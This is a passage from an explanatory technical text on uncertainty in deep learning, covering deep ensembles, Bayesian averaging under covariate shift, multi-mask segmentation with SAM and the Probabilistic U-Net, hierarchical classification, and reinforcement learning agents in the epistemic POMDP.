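| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average and total entropy, and only the last column shows that the rules conflict in the first row. This difference affects which photographs a person should label. A label for the first photograph would be evidence against one of the members, but the second photograph may be too blurred to reveal the animal.

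Researchers commonly treat the mean entropy of the networks' predictions as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement between networks as epistemic uncertainty, but *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls this a modelling convention.

The last row shows a more serious limit. If both members learned the background rule, both will call a camel on grass a cow, and their disagreement will be zero. Ambiguous training data can easily produce this result, since simplicity bias pushes every run towards the same shortcut. This may be why two separately trained networks did so much worse than DivDis on the ambiguous bird images. An ensemble of the 100 BERT copies would probably also have failed on passive sentences, as nearly every copy did, and shown little disagreement.

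### When a better approximation does worse

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports cases where a closer approximation to the Bayesian average does much worse than deep ensembles. This would not be expected if deep ensembles worked because they approximate that average. Covariate shift means that the inputs change between training and use while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. The paper used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that needs a lot of computation and draws weight settings approximately in proportion to their posterior probability.

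On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the resulting average beat a single trained network by more than 5 percentage points, but on heavily pixelated images it scored 44 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the single network. In another test, the researchers trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then brightened the images or added fog. One version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of 10 networks stayed above 90 per cent.

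The MNIST images help to explain why. Their corner pixels are always black, which the computer stores as zero. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so no value of that weight makes the network fit the training data better or worse. The fit term in Bayes' rule is then constant, and the weight's posterior is the same as its prior:

$$p(w\mid D)\;\propto\;p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\;\propto\;p(w)$$

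Every network drawn from the posterior therefore has random weights on the corner pixels. These weights have no effect until noise or fog brightens the corners. Suppose 100 such pixels rise to 0.5 and the prior has a standard deviation of $\alpha$. Each first-layer unit then receives a random addition with a standard deviation of $0.5\times\sqrt{100}\times\alpha=5\alpha$. ReLU units block negative inputs, so averaging over many networks does not cancel these additions as it would in a model that is linear in its weights.

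Ordinary training usually includes a penalty on large weights. The corner weights don't improve the fit, so the penalty pushes them towards zero and the trained network ignores the corners. A deep ensemble averages networks trained this way, so it avoids the problem too. The protection comes mainly from the penalty, because without it the corner weights would keep their random starting values.

Black corners are the simplest example. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in training, their difference is always zero, and the data do not determine how the network should respond when they differ. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any weighted sum of inputs that stays constant across the training set. In convolutional networks, the problem arises within the small patches to which the filters apply. Noise tends to break these regularities, while shifting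 or rotating an image mostly preserves them. Consistent with this, the Bayesian averages coped much better with shifts and rotations.

The researchers then designed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. With this prior, the average was competitive with deep ensembles on many tests, although it still did worse than a single network on images with changed contrast. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires so much computation that even their small networks took hours on eight processors, so the evidence for large networks is indirect.

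These results support the view that settling on one solution can be useful. Networks that respond to the corners in different ways fit the digits equally well, and the Bayesian average includes them all, but training with the penalty produces one that ignores the corners. As in the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, most of the rules that fit are bad ones. The problem is the prior, because nobody who expected noisy corners would have chosen a prior that makes the network respond to them at random.

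### One larger network instead

An ensemble of four networks takes about four times as much computation to train and run as one of its members, and that computation could instead go into a single larger network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* whether an ensemble offers anything that a larger network does not.

Abe and colleagues first measured disagreement in 10 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, with five networks in each. The test images included newly collected photographs of the same categories and artificially corrupted images. As in earlier work, members disagreed more on these images than on the original test set, but they were also individually less certain about them. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and shifted images.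 Any difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement therefore gave little warning of the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty. Abe and colleagues recommend caution in reading disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, especially since exact Bayesian inference, in a case where they could compute it, did produce extra disagreement on unfamiliar data.

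They also compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single wider network. The two had nearly identical Brier scores (the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better), at 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer test set built to resemble it. Both models improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as the correlation between two ensembles of matched quality.

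Accuracy followed the same pattern. Among 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, accuracy on shifted images rose almost linearly with accuracy on the original test set. Ensembles fell on the same line, so their gains on shifted images were about as large as their accuracy on the original test set would predict. Abe and colleagues still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve performance, partly because it is not always easy to train a single network that performs as well.

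This is good evidence that ensembles have no special robustness on standard image benchmarks. It is weaker evidence about cases where two rules fit the training data equally well, because none of the test sets was built to separate such rules. A larger network that had learned only the background rule could be very confident in a wrong answer about a cow on sand. The members of an ensemble might disagree about the same image, which would reveal the uncertainty, but only if they had learned different rules.

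### Training members to disagree

If disagreement is useful, encouraging it during training might help. The same team tested this on 574 ensembles in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023). They used four training penalties that could push the members' predictions apart or, with the sign reversed, pull them together.

Encouraging disagreement among members improved 73 per cent of 86 ensembles of small networks, but it worsened 61 per cent of 134 ensembles of large networks and had no statistically significant effect on another 29 per cent. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49 per cent accuracy with standard training and 70.16 per cent when disagreement was encouraged most strongly. Encouraging agreement harmed 56 per cent of the small-network ensembles tested, but 74 per cent of the large-network ensembles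 did as well as before or better.

Abe and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the ensemble's loss into two parts. For one input with correct answer $y$, the split is

$$-\ln\bar p(y)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\ln p_m(y)\big)-\text{diversity}$$

where diversity is zero if all members give the correct answer the same probability. More diversity lowers the loss, but only if the members do not get worse by a larger amount. Suppose that two members each give the right answer a probability of 0.95, so the loss is 0.05. If a penalty pushes one of them down to 0.60, diversity rises from 0 to 0.03, but the mean loss of the members rises from 0.05 to 0.28, and the ensemble's loss rises to 0.25. The other member can't compensate, because its probability cannot go above 1. Two members that each gave 0.5 could move to 0.9 and 0.1 without changing the average at all.

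Large networks are confident and correct on most inputs, so a penalty that makes their predictions differ mostly worsens good predictions. Small networks make more errors and doubtful predictions, which the penalty can improve. If this explanation is right, the penalty should also help large networks that output unbounded numbers, because one member's overshoot can cancel another's undershoot. Abe and colleagues found that these networks can benefit from the penalty.

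DivDis and D-BAT also train networks to disagree, but only on the unlabelled photographs. The penalties that failed on large networks applied to the training examples, where the correct answer was already known. Abe and colleagues found no earlier work that contradicted their results, because the large gains from disagreement had all come from small networks or extra data. The two sets of findings are compatible, and together they suggest that it matters a great deal which inputs the networks are encouraged to disagree on.

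Combining different architectures adds variety without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles this way and found that mixed ensembles did slightly better than single-architecture ones when their members were of equal quality. But the best ensembles usually consisted of the most accurate networks, even though those networks made nearly the same predictions. In *The known unknowns*, Barclay (2024) quotes Geoff Pleiss, a co-author of both studies, calling this convergence "quite troubling" for measuring uncertainty.

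Pleiss's remark and the finding that separate runs reach different functions can both be true. Fort and colleagues compared separate runs with variants of a single run, and separate runs can differ more than those variants even if all the differences shrink as networks improve. Many of their networks were also weak by current standards, with accuracies between 64 and 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, so they made many errors on which their predictions could differ.

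### The cost for large pretrained models

Training five copies of a large model from scratch usually takes too many computing resources, so methods that need fewer are most useful for the largest models. Gillis and Trappenberg compare the main options. The table lists the resources each method needs relative to a single network, along with their rating of how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Spotting unfamiliar inputs |
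|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ | $M$ | High |
| Random units switched off in each of $S$ predictions | 1 | $S$ | Medium |
| Bell curve over the last layer's weights | Added after training | About 1 | Low |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | 1, as one batch | Low |
| Distance from the training data | 1 | 1 | High |

The ratings are judgements based on different studies, with deep ensembles as the standard for "high". The distance methods in the last row rate well because they check whether an input's features resemble those of the training data. They use one network with one rule, so they can flag an unusual photograph but cannot show that two rules would give different answers for it.

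BatchEnsemble is a method for building several ensemble members from one network. All members share a large set of weights, and each rescales them with a few numbers of its own. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) found the members' predictions to be almost identical, because the shared weights dominate during training. They also cite Kirsch (2025), whose work suggests that separately trained large models may have a similar problem. A large network can itself behave like an ensemble, so an ensemble of such networks is an ensemble of ensembles, and its members may disagree little even when much remains uncertain. If so, low disagreement between large models is weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

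Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times takes much less compute than repeating the pretraining, but the copies then share the solution that pretraining reached. For example, an ensemble of copies fine-tuned from one version of BERT would not have shown the variation in HANS accuracy that D'Amour and colleagues traced to the pretraining seed.

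## Ambiguous images with objects, parts and sub-parts

A user who clicks on a shirt in a photograph may want to select the shirt, its pocket or the whole person. All three answers are correct, and no amount of training data would show which one the user wants. Image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels belong to an object, is therefore a good test of the claim that training reduces several correct answers to one. The marked region is called a mask, and researchers can compare a network's masks with masks made by people, pixel by pixel.

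### Three masks for one click

Meta's 2023 Segment Anything Model (SAM) cuts out whatever object a user points to with clicks or a box. In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) required only that the model output a reasonable mask for at least one object the prompt could refer to.

A network with a single output has trouble even with this, because it blends the valid masks. Suppose that half of the training examples with a click like this one have a mask of the shirt and half have a mask of the person. The shirt's pixels are in both masks, so the network learns to give them a probability near 1. The face and legs are in only one, so they get about 0.5, and the resulting mask matches neither object. With cross-entropy, the network could give probability to both routes for the car at the obstacle, but cross-entropy doesn't help here because one probability per pixel cannot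 express which pixels go together.

SAM instead predicts three masks at once. Mintun and colleagues chose three because nested objects are rarely more than three deep: a whole, a part and a sub-part. Each training example still has only one correct mask, so they calculate the loss of all three outputs and adjust the network only for the output with the lowest:

$$L=\min_{k\in\{1,2,3\}}\ell(\hat y_k,y)$$

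Here $\hat y_k$ is the $k$-th predicted mask and $y$ is the mask in the training example. The table uses invented losses to show the effect for two outputs that start out slightly different.

| Mask in the training example | Loss of output A | Loss of output B | Output that training improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 0.3 | 0.6 | A |
| Whole person | 0.7 | 0.5 | B |

Output A gets better at shirts and output B at people, so neither has to produce a compromise between the two. The technique is older than SAM, and Guzman-Rivera, Batra and Kohli called it multiple choice learning in 2012. However, the outputs don't show how common each answer is. If nine in ten users meant the shirt, A and B could still both reach zero loss, just as they could with an even split.

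An application often needs one mask, so SAM also ranks the three. A small extra part of the network estimates how well each mask fits an object, measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together. This estimate is not the probability that the user meant that object. When the user gives more than one prompt, SAM returns a single mask from a fourth output, because multiple prompts rarely leave much ambiguity.

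Mintun and colleagues compared SAM with a single-output version. They prompted both with a grid of points on each image from LVIS, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted how many of the objects marked by people matched one of up to 1,000 predicted masks. The table gives the average recall, which is the percentage of marked objects found, averaged over stricter and looser definitions of a match.

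| Objects | One output | Three outputs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54.9 | 59.3 |
| Small | 42.8 | 45.5 |
| Medium | 76.7 | 81.6 |
| Large | 74.4 | 86.9 |

The number of masks does not explain the gap. Mintun and colleagues gave the single-output version four times as many points, so it produced about 950 masks per image, compared with about 900 for SAM. The gain was largest for large objects, as one would expect if a click on a large object usually also lands on one of its parts.

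Giving SAM three outputs also improved its top-ranked mask. Professional annotators rated masks from 1 to 10 on seven datasets, seeing only SAM's top-ranked mask for each click. On average, they scored it about 0.4 to 0.9 points higher than the mask from the single-output version. Blending therefore lowers mask quality, but only moderately, and the single-output version still got better ratings than RITM, a strong earlier tool.

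Automatic scores can make this kind of ambiguity look like error. If a shirt covers 30 per cent of the person wearing it, a perfect mask of the shirt has an IoU of 0.3 when the reference mask covers the whole person. SAM's top-ranked mask beat RITM on 16 of 23 datasets by mean IoU. When Mintun and colleagues instead scored the one of SAM's three masks that best matched the reference, SAM beat RITM on all 23, although this gave SAM three attempts and RITM one.

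Adding another click is often the simplest way to resolve the ambiguity. In a test on images of people, mean IoU was about 55 per cent with one click and about 90 per cent with three. A user who can add clicks loses little if SAM returns one mask at a time, but a program that prompts SAM automatically may have no more information to provide.

Three masks may also not include the one the user wants. *Task-Specific Adaptation of Segmentation Foundation Model via Prompt Learning* (2024) gives the example of someone who wants only the skin of a face, when SAM's mask for the whole face includes the hair. Its method learns to adjust the prompts for one task. This deliberately narrows the model to one answer, which is reasonable when every user wants the same thing.

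### Sampling a whole interpretation

A lung scan may show a lesion clearly without showing whether it is cancer, and a doctor would want to know whether one expert in ten or nine in ten would mark it. In *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images*, Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2018) built a network that can generate any number of masks for one image and is trained to produce each mask as often as experts do.

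A patch of fur under a sofa could belong to a cat or a dog. A standard network might give every pixel a 50 per cent chance of each. That is accurate for each pixel, but drawing a label separately for every pixel would almost always produce an animal that is part cat and part dog. With only 10 pixels, all the labels would agree in just 2 of 1,024 equally likely cases, or about 0.2 per cent.

The Probabilistic U-Net solves this with a latent variable, a random quantity that is absent from the data but influences the output. It works in three steps:

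1. One part of the network looks at the image and predicts a bell curve for each of six numbers.
2. The program draws the six numbers, together called $z$, from those curves.
3. A U-Net, a standard design for medical segmentation, combines the same $z$ with its features at every pixel and outputs a mask.

All pixels share one $z$, so they change together, and a second draw gives another complete mask. Extra draws take little compute because only the last few layers have to run again.

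Training uses one image $X$ and one grader's mask $Y$ at a time, drawn at random. An additional network, needed only during training, looks at both and predicts a distribution $Q$ for the values of $z$ that should lead to that mask. The distribution predicted from the image alone is $P$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{z\sim Q(z\mid X,Y)}\big[-\log P_c(Y\mid S(X,z))\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(z\mid X,Y)\,\|\,P(z\mid X)\big)$$

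where $S(X,z)$ is the network's output and $P_c$ is the probability that this output gives to the grader's mask. The first term is small if $z$ leads to the right mask. The second is the KL divergence between $Q$ and $P$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. If two graders disagree about an image, $Q$ favours different values of $z$ for each of them, and $P$ has to spread out to cover both. After training there is no grader's mask to consult, so the program draws $z$ from $P$.

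### Four radiologists and a distance between sets

The main test used LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 lung scans from 1,010 patients. Four radiologists from a pool of 12 marked abnormal lesions on each scan. Each then saw the others' marks anonymously and could revise their own, so the remaining differences are not simple oversights. From these scans, Kohl and colleagues cut out 12,870 small images centred on places where at least one radiologist had marked a lesion. In some, up to three of the four masks are empty. Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that the cropped task is not clinically relevant by itself, because it leaves out the large areas where everyone agrees.

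IoU compares two masks, but this test has to compare a set of generated masks with a set of expert ones. Kohl and colleagues used the squared generalised energy distance:

$$D^2=2\,\mathbb E[d(S,Y)]-\mathbb E[d(S,S')]-\mathbb E[d(Y,Y')]$$

where $d$ is 1 minus the IoU, $S$ and $S'$ are masks from the network, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are masks from the graders. Two empty masks have a distance of zero. Suppose that two graders draw the same outline and two leave the image empty, so that the last term is 0.5. The table gives the distance for three possible networks.

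| Masks from the network | $2\,\mathbb E[d(S,Y)]$ | $\mathbb E[d(S,S')]$ | $D^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the outline | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Outline 90%, empty 10% | 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Outline 50%, empty 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every mask from these networks matches half the graders, so only the middle term differs between them. The distance therefore penalises a network for omitting an answer or giving it at the wrong frequency.

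With 16 masks per image, the Probabilistic U-Net had a mean distance of 0.287, significantly better than an ensemble of U-Nets, a network with several output heads and two other methods. The same network scored 0.811 with a single mask, but nearly all of this difference comes from how the estimate counts pairs of masks. It includes each mask paired with itself, at a distance of zero, and a single mask forms no other pairs. If two independent masks from the network differ by 0.56 on average, the formula reproduces the reported scores for 1, 4, 8 and 16 masks almost exactly. Scores are therefore comparable only when computed from the same number of masks.

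Nobody knows the true frequencies for the lung scans, so Kohl and colleagues also made a task with known frequencies. They randomly renamed five categories in street scenes, for example changing "car" to "car 2" with a probability of 6/17. This gave 32 possible labellings of a scene, with probabilities from 0.5 to 10.9 per cent. The Probabilistic U-Net came close to all of these frequencies. The ensemble did badly because each member trained independently and learned only the most likely labelling. The multi-headed network, trained with a variant of the lowest-loss method, found several labellings but got their frequencies wrong.

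Averaging separate runs therefore cannot restore an answer that every run has dropped. On the lung scans, however, the ensemble was only a little worse than the Probabilistic U-Net at identifying whether graders had disagreed about a lesion's presence. Using the ensemble's masks, the researchers correctly classified 69.9 per cent of images, compared with 73.6 per cent using the U-Net's.

### Coarse and fine readings

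Six numbers for a whole image are too few when several parts of it are uncertain. If a scan shows 10 doubtful lesions and each could be abnormal or normal, there are already $2^{10}=1{,}024$ readings before anyone considers the outlines. Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2019), in *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities*, replaced the single set of numbers with grids at several scales. With four scales, there can be one number for the whole image, then grids of 4, 16 and 64 numbers for smaller and smaller regions. The program draws them from coarse to fine:

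$$P(z_0,\dots,z_3\mid X)=p(z_0\mid X)\,p(z_1\mid z_0,X)\,p(z_2\mid z_0,z_1,X)\,p(z_3\mid z_0,z_1,z_2,X)$$

Each finer sample depends on the coarser ones, so the details can follow from the overall interpretation. Kohl and colleagues tested what each scale had learned by varying it while holding the others at their average values. Varying only the coarsest scale made whole lesions appear and disappear, while varying only the finest mostly moved their edges. Nobody had specified this division, but the loss now has a KL term for every scale, and encoding one global choice in many local numbers increases the sum of these terms.

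Simply adding the reconstruction loss and the KL terms together did not train the coarse-to-fine distributions well. The training procedure instead sets a target for the reconstruction loss and adjusts the balance automatically. Early training puts most of the weight on reproducing the graders' masks, and the weight shifts to the KL terms once the network reaches the target.

The table compares the two designs on the lung images, averaged over 10 random starts. The matched IoU uses the best one-to-one pairing of generated masks with graders' masks. The reconstruction IoU measures how accurately the network can reproduce a mask it has been shown.

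| Measure | Original design, retrained | Hierarchical design |
|---|---|---|
| Squared energy distance (lower is better) | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Matched IoU, all images | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Matched IoU, all four graders saw a lesion | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Reconstruction IoU | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The hierarchical design improved most over the original network on images where all four graders saw a lesion and could differ only about its outline. The original network already handled the presence or absence of a lesion reasonably well, and the finer scales mainly improved the shapes. Part of the gain may come from better training procedures, which changed along with the design.

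Kohl and colleagues introduced the matched IoU because the energy distance can reward variety even when the masks are wrong. Suppose that all four graders draw the same mask. A network that always returns one mask, with an IoU of 0.5 with theirs, has a squared distance of 1. A network that returns endless different masks, none of which overlaps the graders' mask or any other, also has a squared distance of 1. Kohl and colleagues also warn that the network's uncertainty is valid only for images like those it trained on, so it doesn't indicate when the network fails on a different kind of scan.

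### Newer generators on the lung scans

Researchers still use these scans, and most newer methods generate a mask by gradually transforming random noise. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Medical Image Segmentation Estimation via Flow Matching* (2025) trains such a model on one grader's mask, chosen at random each time an image comes up. *Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) reports that its model takes less time to generate 100 masks than other methods of this family. *A Probabilistic Segment Anything Model for Ambiguity-Aware Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) adds a latent variable to SAM. It reports that the model captures the variation between annotators and outperforms earlier probabilistic and dropout methods, but it leaves ambiguity at several scales to future work.

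It is hard to tell how much these models improve on the distances of 0.287 and 0.27, because the papers test on different selections of images. The truncated-flow paper uses 15,096 image slices, the original test used 12,870, and *Probabilistic Modeling of Multi-rater Medical Image Segmentation for Diversity and Personalization* (2025) uses 1,609 images. Comparisons in which one team reruns the older methods on its own selection are therefore more reliable than a ranking compiled from several papers. Researchers also haven't settled on a measure. *Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation Using Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2025) reports the energy distance alongside several alternatives, criticises one of those as well, and proposes its own measure of diversity.

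Even a perfect score would only show that a network reproduces the spread of the radiologists' opinions, because the masks do not record whether the tissue turned out to be cancer. Some versions of the data also redefine "annotator". The paper with 1,609 images sorts the four masks for each image by area and assigns them to four "virtual" annotators, because the real ones varied from scan to scan. A network that imitates the fourth virtual annotator has learned to draw the largest outline, which may not match any real doctor's habit. For a harder test, the paper uses throat cancer scans that were all marked by the same four radiologists.

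### Falling back to a broader category

When the answers are names instead of masks, a network can sometimes avoid the choice by giving a less specific answer. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.4 for husky, 0.4 for malamute and 0.2 for wolf, and a user wants only answers with a probability of at least 0.75. None of the three names qualifies. But huskies and malamutes are both sled dogs, so the classifier can answer "sled dog" with a probability of 0.8.

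This works because "sled dog" is true whichever of the two breeds is right. Masks have no equivalent answer that is correct in either case. A mask of the whole person contains the shirt, but it is wrong for someone who wanted to change the shirt's colour.

A fixed threshold is not the best way to choose the level, according to Deng, Krause and colleagues, in *Hedging Your Bets* (2012). They count any true answer as correct, however broad, and measure how informative it is by

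$$r_v=\log_2 N-\log_2 n_v$$

where $N$ is the number of specific categories and $n_v$ is the number that fall under the answer $v$. Their algorithm, DARTS, looks for the most informative classifier whose accuracy stays above a chosen level. For each image $x$ it picks the answer with the highest value of

$$(r_v+\lambda)\,p(v\mid x)$$

and it adjusts $\lambda$ until the accuracy on a held-out set is just high enough. A higher $\lambda$ makes being right matter more than being specific. If husky, malamute and wolf are the only categories and all are canines, $r_v$ is 1.58 for each of them, 0.58 for "sled dog" and 0 for "canine". The table gives the resulting values.

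| $\lambda$ | Husky | Sled dog | Canine | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0 | Husky (tied with malamute) |
| 1 | 1.03 | 1.27 | 1.00 | Sled dog |
| 3 | 1.83 | 2.87 | 3.00 | Canine |

The accuracy requirement applies to the average over all images rather than to each image, so DARTS can give a risky but informative answer for one image and compensate with safer answers for others.

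On 1,000 categories, an ordinary classifier that always named a specific category was right 41.5 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent accuracy, DARTS still named a specific category for 28 per cent of images, gave an intermediate answer for 55 per cent, and gave the uninformative answer "entity" for 17 per cent. With more than 7,000 specific categories, the shares were 19, 64 and 17 per cent. Image classifiers have improved greatly since 2012, so these figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. The method, however, works with any classifier that outputs reasonable probabilities.

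DARTS chooses the level based on the classifier's uncertainty, without information about what the user wants to know. It also returns only one answer, so "sled dog" doesn't show that two breeds were equally likely. *Level Selector Network for Optimizing Accuracy Specificity Trade Offs* (2019) notes that someone has to supply the tree of categories and the required accuracy in advance.

### What the training data has to preserve

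The segmentation model SAM can keep several answers, but its designer has to fix the number of outputs before training, and three outputs can't cover the 1,024 possible readings of a scan with 10 doubtful lesions. The Probabilistic U-Net, another segmentation model, doesn't need a fixed number, but its training data has to contain the graders' different answers.

The loss uses one image and one mask at a time, so training does not strictly need four masks for every image. In principle, a network could learn the spread of opinion from many similar images, each marked by a different radiologist. Several masks per image matter more for testing, because without them there is nothing to compare the predicted spread with. For this reason, *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) recommends such data for evaluating uncertainty methods.

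Merging experts' answers into a single label removes the minority answers. If three radiologists mark a lesion and one does not, and a hospital stores only the majority's decision, the stored label is "lesion", just as if all four had agreed. If the hospital treats every scan this way, a network with a latent variable has no disagreement to reproduce, and extra output heads have no second answer to learn. The network will probably return the majority answer with confidence. A held-out test with the same merged labels will count that answer as correct, so the score will not show that a quarter of the experts disagreed.

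If the conflicting masks stay in the data but the network has only one output, it will blend them, as the single-output version of SAM did. The blurred mask shows users that the boundary is uncertain. Training on merged labels produces a clean mask that hides this uncertainty. That is usually good enough for photo editing, since a user who dislikes the mask can click again. But a doctor who sees only the majority's outline may have no reason to order a test that would settle the question.

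## Agents that must act before they know which situation they are in

A doctor who is unsure about a lesion can order another test before treating it, but an agent (a system that chooses a series of actions) often has to learn about its situation by acting, and its mistakes have consequences. Agents are therefore the clearest test of the claim that a fixed solution fails when the context calls for a different one.

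Researchers usually train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. With practice it learns to read every training map perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it can read only 80 per cent of new maps, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

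The new zoo can come from the same source as the training zoos, and its map shows exactly where the otters are. The robot is uncertain only because it has seen too few maps to learn how to read every map.

### Missing knowledge as a hidden state

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available, a reward for each action, and probabilities for the next state. The agent sees the whole current state, and there is always a best policy that needs neither memory nor randomness. In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden, and an agent can often do better by remembering what has happened so far.

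Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training turns the first kind of problem into the second. After training on data $D$, many environments $M$ may still be possible, each with a posterior probability $p(M\mid D)$. In what they call the epistemic POMDP, each episode (one attempt at the task) begins by drawing one of these environments at random. The environment stays the same for the whole episode, and the agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in. The expected score of a policy $\pi$ is

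$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{M\sim p(M\mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is its expected total reward in environment $M$. If the prior is right, this equals the policy's expected score at test time. The formula averages over the rules that fit, as Bayesian model averaging does, but it averages the scores of a whole course of action instead of single predictions. That difference matters when the agent can learn from its mistakes.

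### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent sees an image and guesses its label. A wrong guess loses one point, and the agent guesses again for the same image. A right guess ends the game with no penalty. Suppose a new image has three possible labels, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

An agent trained in the usual way learns the right label for every training image, so it never needs a second guess on those images. On a new image, it picks the most likely label. If that label is wrong, which happens half the time, the agent keeps picking it and never finishes, because the image has not changed and the policy has no memory.

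An agent without memory can do better by guessing at random. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $\pi_y$ each time, it needs $1/\pi_y$ guesses on average when $y$ is right, so the expected number of guesses is

$$\sum_y \frac{p_y}{\pi_y}$$

The expected number of guesses is smallest when $\pi_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$, which here means guessing the three labels 42, 32 and 26 per cent of the time. It is then $(\sqrt{0.5}+\sqrt{0.3}+\sqrt{0.2})^2\approx 2.9$. Guessing in proportion to the probabilities themselves takes 3 guesses on average, the same as guessing each label equally often.

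An agent with memory can try the labels from most to least probable and never repeat one. It needs $0.5\times1+0.3\times2+0.2\times3=1.7$ guesses on average. The table compares the three strategies under the 20-guess limit that Ghosh and colleagues set.

| Strategy | Average number of guesses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the most likely label | Never finishes half the time | −10 |
| Guess at random, using square roots | 2.9 | −1.9 |
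| Eliminate wrong guesses | 1.7 | −0.7 |

If the agent had only one guess, the most likely label would be the best choice. Settling on one answer is therefore right for ordinary classification, but it hurts performance when the agent can try again.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this with 10,000 training images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They compared a standard reinforcement learning agent with two others. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other used an ordinary classifier and worked down its ranking of the labels, eliminating those that were wrong. All three performed equally well in training, but the standard agent did worst on new images. A network can therefore settle on one rule without doing badly on this task, as long as the agent tries another answer after a mistake.

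### How badly the best training policy can do

A policy can be the best one in almost every possible environment and still have a terrible expected score. In a proof by Ghosh and colleagues, the agent can either stay, which pays nothing, or switch. Switching pays 1 point in environment A and costs $c$ points in environment B. Suppose that B has a probability of 1 per cent and $c$ is 199. "Always switch" is then the best policy with 99 per cent probability, but its expected reward per step is

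$$0.99\times1-0.01\times199=-1$$

An agent that chose at random between staying and switching would lose only half as much, and one that always stayed would lose nothing. Since $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the policy that usually wins can do arbitrarily badly.

The best choice under uncertainty may even be wrong in every environment. Suppose A and B are equally likely, and the agent can use one of two switches or stay, which gives a reward of 0. The first switch gives 1 in A and −2 in B, and the second gives −2 in A and 1 in B. Without memory, the agent should always stay, although staying is not the best action in either environment. An agent that could see and remember its rewards would do much better, because it could try one switch, losing half a point on average, and then earn 1 point on every later step.

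These worst cases show what is possible rather than what usually happens. They also rule out the simple remedy of making the agent act more randomly everywhere. Suppose an agent has to make 10 choices in a row, and the goal lies either at the end of 10 lefts or at the end of 10 rights. If it can't remember failed attempts, it should choose the first direction at random and then keep going the same way, which succeeds on half of its attempts. If it also went the wrong way 10 per cent of the time at each of the nine later choices, it would succeed on only about 19 per cent of attempts. A method therefore has to identify where the agent is uncertain, because randomness helps there and does harm elsewhere.

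### Linked policies on unfamiliar levels

Nobody can list all the environments compatible with the training data for a realistic game. LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), the method that Ghosh and colleagues propose, uses a small number of policies instead:

1. Draw several random samples of the training levels, with repeats, and treat each sample as one possible environment.
2. Train a separate policy on each sample.
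3. Penalise each policy for differing from a combined policy.
4. Use the combined policy on new levels.

The loss for policy $\pi_i$ is

$$\mathcal L(\pi_i)=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi)\big],\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_j\pi_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_j\pi_j(a'\mid s)}$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The combined policy $\pi$ gives each action $a$ in state $s$ the highest probability that any member gives it, then scales the results to add up to 1. If three of four policies go left with probability 0.9 and the fourth goes right with probability 0.9, a plain average would go right 30 per cent of the time. LEEP goes right half the time, so it keeps an option that only one member favours.

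LEEP's penalty pulls the members together, whereas DivDis and D-BAT push theirs apart. LEEP needs this because it combines the members into one policy, and Ghosh and colleagues can guarantee that policy a good score only if the members do well and do not differ too much from it.

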